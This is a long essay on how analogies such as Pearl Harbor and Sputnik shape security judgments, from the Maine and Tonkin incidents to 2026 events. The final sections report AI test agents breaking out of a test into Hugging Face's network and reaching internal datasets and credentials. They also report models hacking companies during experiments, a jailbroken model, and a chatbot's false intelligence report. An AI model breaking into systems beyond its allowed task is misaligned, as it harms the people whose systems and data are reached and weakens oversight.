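### Would society collapse?

In a 2011 paper, Lawson disputes a different part of the story, the claim that panic and social collapse would follow if hackers knocked out critical infrastructure. He grants, for the sake of argument, that hackers could do this. Since there had been no cyberattack on that scale, he examines how people behaved when bombs, storms and accidents had similar effects.

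Military theorists of the 1920s wrongly thought that modern cities were so interdependent that air raids would quickly paralyse them. During the Second World War, Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation, and studies of bombed populations found little chaos or looting. In Hiroshima, survivors began search and rescue within minutes of the atomic explosion, and some trams were running the next day. After the war, the American military paid for research on disasters because it feared that civilians would collapse under nuclear attack. The researchers repeatedly found that panic is rare and that survivors mostly help one another.

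In August 2003 a power failure affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada for two days, and many people at first suspected terrorists. New Yorkers directed traffic themselves. Estimates of the economic cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, and one report attributed as many as eleven deaths to the failure.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a cyberattack would "paralyze" the nation, but it does not show that the damage would be small. Eleven deaths and a cost of several billion dollars are serious harm from two days without power. Most of Lawson's peacetime cases were short or regional, with help available from outside. An attack that kept the power off for weeks across a continent would have no close precedent. The research also does not count against Wirtz, whose scenario requires confused military units rather than panicking civilians. Gregory Rattray,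 another contributor to the 2014 report, reaches a conclusion close to Lawson's. Strategic bombing mostly failed to produce the effects its planners wanted, while aircraft supporting armies and fleets transformed warfare, and Rattray thinks cyberattacks may follow the same course.

Lawson worries that doom scenarios lead governments to prefer military control to resilience, and to strike at enemies online in ways that could escalate. But exaggerated fear can also make a government timid. He cites the historian Tami Davis Biddle, who found that fear of a massive German air attack strongly influenced Britain's reluctance to confront Hitler. An earlier doom scenario thus contributed some of the caution that people now cite Munich to warn against.

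### Budgets, laws and doctrine

It is much easier to show that the phrase entered official language than that it changed what the government did. Cyber Command's commander put Pearl Harbor in the title of a strategic assessment, and the command then sponsored a project to find useful analogies.

In May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive on protecting critical infrastructure. It made the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center responsible for warning of attacks and investigating them. The National Security Archive connects the directive to Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise, but the FBI had set up the centre in February, and the White House was already considering the infrastructure commission's recommendations. The Pentagon had also told Congress before the story broke that it would spend about $3.6 billion on information security from 1999 to 2002.

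The Center for Inquiry (2006), a sceptics' organization, makes the most specific claim about money. The new centre had to fight terrorists and hackers from the same budget. According to the Center for Inquiry, fears of an electronic Pearl Harbor led the new centre to spend every increase that Congress had intended for counterterrorism on FBI agents to pursue hackers. If this is right, the analogy diverted money from counterterrorism in the years before September 11. However, the article is a polemic that relies on an earlier book, and hiring records cannot show whether officials were responding to the phrase or to break-ins like Solar Sunrise.

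Lawson lists the creation of Cyber Command and of a White House cybersecurity coordinator among the results of doom scenarios. Both came soon after real incidents, including large cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. Panetta gave his 2012 speech partly to win support for a cybersecurity bill, but the Senate blocked the bill the following month.

One way to estimate the phrase's effect would be to look at countries where Pearl Harbor means less. After the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, the speaker of its parliament, Ene Ergma, compared them to a nuclear explosion, and NATO set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn in response. A scientist at that centre later wrote that the attacks' immediate effects had been minimal or non-existent.

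## "Sputnik moments" from 1957 to DeepSeek

A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's sudden technical success that people read as proof that they are falling behind in a race. The comparison assumes an answer to who is ahead, whereas a comparison to Pearl Harbor assumes an answer to who attacked. The rival need not have attacked anyone, or even have meant the event as a challenge.

### What the launch proved

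On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, a satellite weighing about 185 pounds, into orbit. In August it had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Many Americans took the satellite as confirmation that Soviet missiles could now reach them.

The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a secret estimate from December 1957, judged that the Soviet missile tests and satellite launches had probably used the same main rocket stages. Even the first, light satellite needed about as much propulsion as an ICBM, so its launch was good evidence of thrust.

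Sputnik was much weaker evidence of accuracy. A satellite launch can succeed even if the orbit is slightly wrong, but the CIA assumed that the Soviets wanted a missile that would land within five nautical miles of its target half the time. Errors that did not matter in orbit would be far too large for that. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff even thought that the August and September firings had mainly been rehearsals for the satellite, and that the ICBM's own flight tests had not begun. Nor could anyone tell from one launch how many missiles the Soviets would build, which soon became the main question.

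### Eisenhower's first response

President Dwight Eisenhower made most of these distinctions in public five days after the launch. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1957) said that the satellite raised his apprehensions "not one iota". He agreed that it proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets, which he called important, but pointed out that nobody knew how accurate the rockets were. When a reporter asked whether American scientists should have realized that they were in a race, Eisenhower said no, because the American satellite was a scientific project, due by the end of 1958, and nobody had ever asked him for money to speed it up.

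The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) show that he took the same position in private the next day. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said that the launch had not been a surprise. A year earlier, his analysts had estimated that the Soviets could orbit a satellite any time after November 1957, so they were wrong by only a few weeks. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, admitted that Soviet rocketry was better than the government had thought. But he also saw an advantage in the launch, because Sputnik had flown over nearly every country without protest, which helped establish that space was open to all satellites, including future American reconnaissance satellites.

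Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, worried that the whole scientific community would be drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians. Eisenhower told his officials to say that they had a good plan and would stick to it. But Arthur Larson, who ran the government's information agency, wondered how much damage repeated defeats would do, and suggested planning to win the next big contest, perhaps by reaching the moon.

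According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, the public furor over Sputnik took several days to build, while commentators worked out what the launch meant for national security. Ryan and Keeley write in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that neither the press nor the public believed Eisenhower's reassurances. Newspapers reported that the CIA had failed to give warning, and people still repeat the claim.

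### From a satellite to a missile gap

The government's forecasts also became more alarming. The CIA's December briefing *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) reported that analysts now expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, rather than in 1960 or 1961. The full estimate put the first force at up to 10 missiles, growing to 100 a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the start, between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

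The figure of 500 came from an earlier forecast of Soviet bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. American intelligence had predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers because it calculated that the Soviets would need that many to destroy the American targets they were thought to have in mind. By 1957 CIA analysts had found that the Soviet bomber factory was making only about half as many as predicted, which should have cast doubt on the assumed Soviet plan. Instead, Kaplan writes, Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts about missiles allowed analysts to keep assuming the same plan and the same number, with ICBMs in place of bombers.

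Bird and Bird themselves judge the estimates less harshly, calling them "reasonable, although erroneous". By February 1960 the forecasts had come down, but they were still far too high.

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Main forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

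The main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* records that every agency thought a force of more than 200 unlikely. The agencies disagreed only about where in the forecast range the true figure was likely to fall.

There had been signs that something was wrong. By August 1959 the Soviets had tested 25 ICBMs. A panel of experts had expected 30 to 40, and concluded that this was not a crash programme. Nobody could find an operational launch site outside the test range, but spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles could have been in the areas they had missed. Khrushchev had also claimed in February 1959 that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

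The Soviets had decided to deploy very few missiles of the type that carried Sputnik. The rocket was excellent for launching satellites but made a poor weapon, because its very cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and it needed an enormous launch site. People who inferred from Sputnik that the Soviets had a missile force were misled by the rocket's success in launching a satellite.

American reconnaissance satellites began to return pictures in August 1960, and the following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the American estimate fell to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably had been since 1959. The supposed gap had already been a prominent issue in the 1960 election, which Kennedy won.

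Sputnik was only one cause of this mistake, along with Soviet secrecy, Khrushchev's bluffing and the Air Force's interest in high estimates of Soviet forces. The launch made the mistake easier to believe because anyone with a radio could confirm that the Soviets had put a satellite in orbit before the United States.

### What changed after Sputnik

| Measure | Already under way | After the launch |
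|---|---|---|
| NASA, the civilian space agency | An aeronautics agency and several military groups were working on rockets and space | A 1958 law combined much of the work in one organization |
| ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | The armed services ran separate, often rival, programmes | Eisenhower created it in February 1958 |
| National Defense Education Act | The Senate had passed school aid bills that died in the House | Eisenhower signed it in September 1958 |
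| Missiles | Atlas, Titan, Thor, Jupiter and Polaris were in development | Officials sped them up and began another, Minuteman |

Historians disagree about how much of this Sputnik caused. NASA's history of the early space programme (2023) concludes that the ingredients for space exploration were already in place and that the crisis led to the law that combined them. *Eisenhower's Parallel Track* (Shanahan, 2014) argues that Eisenhower's space policy was not a reaction to the launch at all. Both can be largely right, because Eisenhower had a space policy before Sputnik but no space agency.

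The strongest evidence that Sputnik affected missile policy is that the government changed direction. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*, the National Security Council kept Atlas at the highest priority in August 1957 but lowered Titan's, cut back production of Thor and Jupiter, and restricted contractors' overtime. *Neil H. McElroy*, an official biography of the man who became secretary of defense on 9 October, reports that he soon ordered Thor and Jupiter into production before their final tests and sped up the other missile programs, including Titan. The Soviet missile test in August might eventually have produced the same reversal, but it had not done so by October. Total defence funding hardly changed, going from $41.1 billion for 1958 to $42.1 billion for 1959 and $40.2 billion for 1960.

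The education law is the best evidence that Sputnik had an effect. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, told the story in the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). For years the Senate had passed bills to help public schools, and the House had killed them because of the Chamber of Commerce's opposition to federal involvement and quarrels over race, religion and communism. After the launch, McClure wrote a memo to the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, saying that this was their opportunity. The staff collected proposals from scientific societies, language teachers and others, and had a bill by January. McClure thought the bill's title was "God-awful", but he had invented it because nobody could easily vote against national defense.

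Accounts differ on how much of the bill existed before Sputnik. The Senate Historical Office's career summary, *Stewart E. McClure*, says that McClure proposed repackaging a bill already under consideration, but he remembered assembling a new one. In the House, Carl Elliott's staff were already travelling to hold hearings on education when Sputnik went up. A former aide recalls in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that Elliott phoned and told them to come home because this was their chance. On either account, these legislators already had their goal before the launch. The launch weakened their opponents, and a stalemate that had lasted for years ended within a year.

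### The phrase after the Cold War

McClure had found that fear of a rival could get a bill passed, which helps explain why politicians kept returning to Sputnik. In January 2011 President Barack Obama told Congress that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment" as he sought money for biomedical research, information technology and clean energy. That August, after a fight over the national debt, he signed a law capping much of the government's spending, which suggests that the phrase was not enough without a visible threat like the satellite to frighten voters.

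In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, later called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* he wrote that more than 280 million Chinese people had watched the match. He was explaining China's enthusiasm for AI to foreign readers, and his fund invested in Chinese AI companies.

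In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. DeepMind had not been competing with China, but two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that AlphaGo's match had impressed Chinese politicians and helped bring money into the field. Their account is better evidence of AlphaGo's influence than the dates alone, though they benefited from the money. But China had already listed AI among its priorities in an industrial policy of July 2015, eight months before the match, so AlphaGo probably made the plan bigger or earlier rather than causing it.

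**The hypersonic test, 2021.** In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had tested a weapon that flew around the world before gliding towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound. China's foreign ministry said it was a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he didn't know whether it was quite a Sputnik moment, but it was "very close to that". He wanted Americans to take China's military progress seriously, but did not call for a particular programme in that remark.

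Before the test, the Pentagon requested $3.8 billion for hypersonic research, up 19% from $3.2 billion. Its next request was $4.7 billion, up 24%. The test seems to have added at most a little to a rise already under way. As in 1957, one flight also revealed little about how many weapons China would build.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Six days later the American venture investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment". The next day the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

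Much of the shock came from a figure of about $5.6 million, which covered only the computing for the final training of V3, the earlier model on which R1 was based. It left out earlier research and experiments. Investors who took it for the full cost of the model made a mistake much like inferring a missile's accuracy from a satellite launch. R1 was still evidence that a Chinese company was close behind the American leaders.

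People drew different conclusions from the comparison. Andreessen had long opposed strict regulation of AI, but he also praised R1 as a gift to the world because anyone could download it, so his post was not simply a call to arms. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, thought R1 was roughly in line with steadily falling costs, and argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Others concluded that the existing limits had failed.

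Two measures often mentioned alongside R1 came before Andreessen's post. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project of up to $500 billion, on 21 January, and Trump ordered an AI action plan on 23 January. The plan, titled "Winning the Race", appeared in July. R1 may well have affected the plan's contents, but that cannot be inferred from the order of events. Texas and Australia did respond directly, banning DeepSeek from government devices within about two weeks, but mainly because they feared losing data.

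By 2026, commentators no longer needed a particular event to make the comparison. In *China's Sputnik moment*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about Trump's AI talent reserve, Siskind (2026) wrote that today's Sputnik is an AI model trained in China. Her article was already about the reserve, so it can't have led to the reserve's creation.

### A race with no agreed finish

The comparison with Sputnik assumes that there is a race, that both sides are running it, and that the latest event shows who is winning. Eisenhower disputed the first two assumptions in 1957. The third proved wrong, because the Americans built a large missile force before the Soviets did, even though the Soviets had orbited the first satellite. There was also no finish line until Kennedy chose the moon in 1961, and there is no agreed equivalent for AI.

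Once people believe they are in a race, even a rival's failure can look like progress. In October 1960 a Soviet missile exploded during its launch, killing or injuring hundreds of people, among them the commander of the missile forces. Moscow said he had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed unusual flights to the test range and a three-month pause in launches, and gradually worked out that a new type of ICBM had blown up on its first test. The accident was equally good evidence that the Soviets had a second type of ICBM and that it did not yet work. An official worried about falling behind would remember the first point more easily, and could interpret an accident with a rival's AI system in the same way.

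Supporters of the analogy can point to the education law, which paid for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. That teaching was worth having whether or not the Soviets were ahead, and so was much of the research that ARPA and NASA later funded. McElroy's decision to produce missiles before their final tests is harder to defend, because its value depended on a gap that did not exist. Some of the Jupiters he rushed into production were deployed in Turkey, and Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw them in 1962.

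## Accidents and false reports taken for attacks

Officials who think of Munich or Pearl Harbor after an ambiguous event are likely to see it as hostile. They would doubt that if they thought of past cases in which a government or the public saw a hostile act in what was probably an accident, a mistake or nothing at all.

### The USS Maine, 1898

The American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour on the evening of 15 February 1898, killing about 266 men. Cuba was a Spanish colony in revolt, and President William McKinley had sent the ship there in January to protect American citizens after riots in the city. The explosion destroyed the forward part of the hull, where the powder magazines were. The captain, Charles Sigsbee, cabled that the public should suspend judgment until he could report further.

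The day after the USS *Maine* exploded in Havana harbor in 1898, Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, blamed "dirty treachery" by the Spaniards in a private letter. William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* reported that an enemy had done it. Neither needed to recall a particular past event to reach this conclusion, since American newspapers had been printing accounts of Spanish cruelty in Cuba for three years. Philip Alger, the navy's leading explosives expert, told a Washington newspaper that week that a fire inside the ship was the more likely cause. Coal can ignite on its own, and bunker fires had already threatened the magazines of other American warships.

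A naval court of inquiry sat for four weeks. Divers had found part of the keel and bottom plating bent upward, and the court concluded that a mine under the ship had set off the magazines. A Spanish inquiry blamed an internal explosion, pointing out that witnesses had seen neither the column of water nor the dead fish that a mine would normally produce.

The American court could not say who had laid the mine. It might have been Spanish officers, Spanish loyalists acting without orders, or Cuban rebels who wanted the United States in the war. In April McKinley told Congress that the explosion, whatever its exterior cause, proved that Spain could not protect a visiting ship in its own harbour. The two countries were at war before the end of the month. "Remember the Maine" became the slogan, though the revolt and the suffering of Cuban civilians might have led to war anyway.

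In 1911 the Army Corps of Engineers built a dam around the wreck of the USS *Maine* and pumped out the water. A second naval board again found evidence of a mine, though at a different place in the hull. Admiral Hyman Rickover later had two engineers re-examine the photographs and drawings from 1911. His study, *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (1976), concluded that an internal explosion could have caused the damage to the hull and that there was no technical evidence of a mine. It judged the most probable cause to be a fire in a coal bunker next to a magazine. A 1998 computer study for *National Geographic* did not rule out a mine, so an accident is the best explanation but not a proven one.

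### Two nights in the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats this attack as beyond doubt. President Johnson did not retaliate. Two nights later, the *Maddox* returned with a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had warned that another attack seemed imminent. In darkness and bad weather, the crews reported hostile boats on radar and more than twenty torpedoes in the water.

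The earlier attack was an unusually good match for this event. It had involved the same ship and the same opponent in nearly the same waters only two days before, so the crews had good reason to expect another attack. They were also more likely to mistake any odd noise for a torpedo.

Some of the evidence cast doubt on the reported attack. Each boat carried two torpedoes, so the more than twenty torpedoes reported would have required at least eleven boats, and nothing had hit either destroyer. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, cabled within hours that freak weather effects on the radar and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports. He suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. Robert McNamara and the admirals in the Pacific asked for confirmation, but intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to describe a battle reassured them. Late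 that evening Johnson announced air raids on North Vietnam. On 7 August Congress passed a resolution authorizing him to use force in Southeast Asia, and he relied on it when he sent an army to Vietnam in 1965.

Witnesses disagreed about whether the attack happened. James Stockdale, a navy pilot who flew over the destroyers that night, said twenty years later that "there were no boats", according to the NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*. A 2010 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings* treats the attack as real. It cites men who believed that lights they had seen came from small, fast boats, and two pilots who saw gun flashes on the surface. The flashes are weak evidence because the destroyers were firing their own guns.

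The best evidence against the attack comes from the intercepts. The NSA historian Robert Hanyok studied them in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, written in 2001 for the agency's classified journal. He found that the North Vietnamese navy had spent that night salvaging boats damaged on 2 August, and concluded that the second attack never happened and that the NSA had presented its intercepts in a way that kept decision makers from getting the complete story. According to a New York Times report reprinted in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok*, people familiar with the study said Hanyok accused NSA officers of deliberately distorting the evidence to cover up their mistakes.

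Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, wrote a rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He found Hanyok's case against a second attack convincing but disputed other parts of the study, which Hanyok defended in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). If Hanyok is right, Johnson could not have learned from the intelligence he received that day that there was no second attack, but he did have Herrick's cable and could have waited. Hanyok also says Johnson already wanted the resolution, which would have made him less eager to look for reasons to doubt the attack.

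### The Yinhe, 1993

In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied the charge. The suspicion had some basis, since China had sold Iran anti-ship missiles in the 1980s. American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, and the United States asked governments in the region to keep it out of their ports, so it waited at sea for about three weeks.

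The two governments finally agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials, assisted by American advisers, checked every container in the presence of Chinese representatives. On 4 September the parties signed a statement that the chemicals were not on board. The United States declined to apologize, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, all of which had proved wrong.

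Several sources are much stronger evidence than one only if they did not get the story from each other. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a ship is carrying the chemicals, and that two informants say it is. Each report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 80% if the informants are independent, but only to 50% if the second is repeating what the first told him. Washington never published enough to show whether its sources on the *Yinhe* were independent.

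The dispute delayed the ship and left a lasting grievance in China, but nobody fired a shot. The United States eventually tested its claim in a way both sides could observe, though it could have sent marines aboard in the first week.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than twenty people. Everyone knew who had dropped the bombs, but people disagreed about whether the Americans had known what they were hitting.

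CIA director George Tenet told Congress in July 1999 that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was bombed because his agency had chosen the target and got its location wrong. The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. An officer had worked out the position from street numbers on parallel streets, a method unsuited to aiming bombs. The databases that should have flagged the embassy still listed it at its former address. One intelligence officer suspected a mistake and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. President Clinton apologized, the United States paid compensation, and in 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

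China's government called this explanation unconvincing, and many Chinese people still reject it. They point out that the embassy was clearly marked, that American diplomats knew where it was, and that the bombs hit it precisely. Tenet said it was the only target the CIA proposed in the campaign. China had also opposed the war. In October 1999 the British newspaper *The Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* quoted unnamed NATO officers as saying that NATO bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. The American and British governments denied this.

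The precision of the strike is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because guided bombs fly to the coordinates they are given and would have hit the building whether or not the planners knew it was an embassy. The CIA's inexperience in choosing targets looks suspicious to anyone who assumes the agency is competent, but it also makes a mistake more likely. A deliberate attack would have risked a crisis with a nuclear power for a small military gain. The published evidence suggests that an error is more likely than a deliberate attack, but Chinese critics had to trust the United States' account of its own files.

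The Chinese also had their own precedents. The *People's Daily* reminded its readers that the year was 1999 and not 1899, recalling the era when foreign powers plundered Beijing. The *Yinhe* affair had happened only six years earlier. Someone who thought first of those events would start out believing that malice was very likely, and the American explanation of old maps and wrong addresses would sound like an excuse.

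### A chatbot's report, 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. On 18 September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false.

According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN's story, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

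In the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four CNN sources said that the military had planned to intercept the ship. Only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and only two said that military aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false", which is a factual claim, and said it "almost started a war", which is that person's guess about what China would have done.

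Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. It is unclear whether a routine check caught the error or somebody happened to be suspicious. The episode is much less worrying if it was a routine check, because that would probably catch the next such report too.

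The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment. AFP also asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, but got no immediate answer, according to its report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. It could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. On 1 October, AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender wrote in The Guardian that no other major outlet had verified the story, as quoted in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026).

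As with the Solar Sunrise intrusions of 1998, a crisis in the region made a hostile explanation easy to believe. Planners could also have recalled a recent success. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a blog post that cites the Wall Street Journal, notes that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean a few months earlier and seized Chinese-made parts thought to be for Iran's missile program. It is not known whether anyone planning the 2026 operation had that seizure in mind.

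Global Times' Chinese-language article *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026) compared the episode to two American intelligence failures. One was the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which the United States used to justify its 2003 invasion. The other was the 1998 missile strike on a medicine factory in Sudan, which the US government had linked to chemical weapons on evidence that many experts later rejected. The article also reported that many people online thought the US military was blaming AI for weaknesses in its own analysis.

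American officials made similar mistakes over the *Yinhe* and the Belgrade embassy without any chatbot, but AI may have made this one harder to notice. By combining public and secret material, the chatbot could make a single guess look like a conclusion supported by two kinds of evidence. The second use of AI then put the guess into a format that officers associate with checked work.

The *Yinhe* is the closest precedent, because it too was a Chinese ship in the Middle East that American officials wrongly suspected of carrying weapons material. Neither Global Times article mentions it. Shen Yi of Fudan University, one of the Chinese experts Feng interviewed, wanted China and the United States to set up ways of keeping technical failures from turning into security crises, a proposal that would suit both cases. The other, Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime,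 wanted analysts to check information against several sources.

Western critics mostly compared the ship report with a danger that has not yet happened. The Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts it with the fear that AI systems will turn against humanity, which was receiving far more attention. Gebru and Bender make the same contrast and complain that the episode did not spur lawmakers to act. Agreeing that it deserved more attention does not require believing that the other fear is imaginary.

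### Why Pearl Harbor comes to mind first

People had reasons to doubt each of these events early on, but in two cases the public waited decades for the correction.

| Event | Deaths | Who doubted early | When the correction came |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maine* | About 266 | An explosives expert, within days | 1976, after 78 years |
| Second Tonkin incident | None on the destroyers | The patrol's commander, within hours | In secret in 2001, in public in 2005 |
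| *Yinhe* | None | China, at once | After about six weeks |
| Belgrade embassy | 3 | An intelligence officer, before the strike | NATO admitted an error within a day; China rejected the explanation |
| 2026 ship report | None | Officials, just before the boarding | In public after some months |

By the time Rickover published his study, few people who remembered 1898 were still alive, and most Americans had learned about the *Maine* from the slogan "Remember the *Maine*." In the case of Pearl Harbor, Americans knew the basic facts within a day, and those facts did not need correcting later.

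Governments can also delay a correction. The New York Times, as quoted by History News Network, reported that senior NSA officials had tried to keep Hanyok's study secret because they were "fearful" that people would compare it with the flawed intelligence on Iraq. The study came out in 2005, two years after the invasion of Iraq.

Robert Jervis thought that people learn most from events with important consequences for themselves or their country. A false alarm that officials catch in time has almost no such consequences, so the best examples of successful doubt are the easiest to forget. An accident is also less useful for predicting what will happen next. Officials who compare a new event to Pearl Harbor can infer an enemy, a motive and a likely next move, whereas a comparison to the *Maine* gives them only a reason to keep investigating.

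Which events people remember also depends on who suffered. Most Americans know little about the *Yinhe* or the Belgrade bombing, but both are well known in China, where people remember them as wrongs done to their country. An American official would learn from these events to distrust American intelligence, while a Chinese official could learn to assume that an American "accident" was deliberate.

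### The risk of too much doubt

These cases all involve mistakes, so they do not show how often reported attacks turn out to be false. Estimating that would require counting the true reports as well. The Gulf of Tonkin case includes a true report, the first from the *Maddox* on 2 August, and anyone who dismissed it as the work of nervous sailors would have been wrong.

An innocent explanation can mislead people just as an analogy with an attack can. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two army radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft, which turned out to be Japanese. The officer on duty knew that American bombers were due from California and told the operators not to worry.

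The memory of a false report can also discredit a true one. In the weeks before February 2022, American and British officials warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Many journalists and some European officials were sceptical, partly because American intelligence had wrongly reported before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that the country had weapons of mass destruction. The comparison showed that American intelligence could be badly wrong. But in 2022, public commercial satellite pictures showed Russian troops massing at the border, which gave the warning some support independent of the American government.

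In June 2019 explosions damaged two tankers in the Gulf of Oman. The United States blamed Iran, Iran denied it, and commentators quickly recalled the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964. The main question in 1964 was whether any attack had taken place, whereas the tankers were visibly damaged and the question was who had done it. The events of 1964 were a reason not to take the American government's word that Iran was responsible, but they were not evidence that Iran was innocent.

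## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that AI agents had broken into part of its network. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Hugging Face could not say who was running these agents. On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that its own models were responsible for the break-in, which happened during a test.

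For five days, the Hugging Face intrusion was an ambiguous attack, much like the Solar Sunrise intrusions of 1998, which some American officials suspected Iraq of carrying out. Nobody seems to have publicly blamed a state for the 2026 intrusion.

### Guesses before 21 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had told law enforcement. It named no suspect. The company also did not know which model was driving the agents, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken hosted model is a commercial model that a user has tricked into ignoring its safety rules, and an open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Both possibilities suggest that an outsider misused a model somebody else had made.

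Clément Delangue, the chief executive, also thought an outsider was behind the attack. On 20 July he said that his team had probably caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). OpenAI's staff had started the test, but no human attackers were waiting to take over.

Neither guess included the possibility that an AI company's own test had gone wrong. In the formula R = P × L, leaving out a hypothesis sets P, its prior odds, to zero, so no evidence can raise R. Hugging Face had noticed that the agents appeared to be built on a tool for security research. Criminals can use such tools too, but this clue fitted an escaped test at least as well.

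An escaped test would be an obvious possible cause today. In Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at Georgia Tech, lists later disclosures that Anthropic's Claude had hacked four companies' systems and Google's Gemini had hacked three during security experiments. These cases do not show what share of AI break-ins are escaped tests, because they leave out the break-ins that people used AI agents to commit on purpose.

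### Why nobody blamed a state

There were recent precedents for blaming either a state or criminals. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for spying. CryptoSlate's *How Anthropic stopped AI agents working for Chinese state-sponsored spy campaign* described this as the first largely autonomous campaign of its kind. Earlier in July the security company Sysdig had documented Jadepuffer, which it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack.

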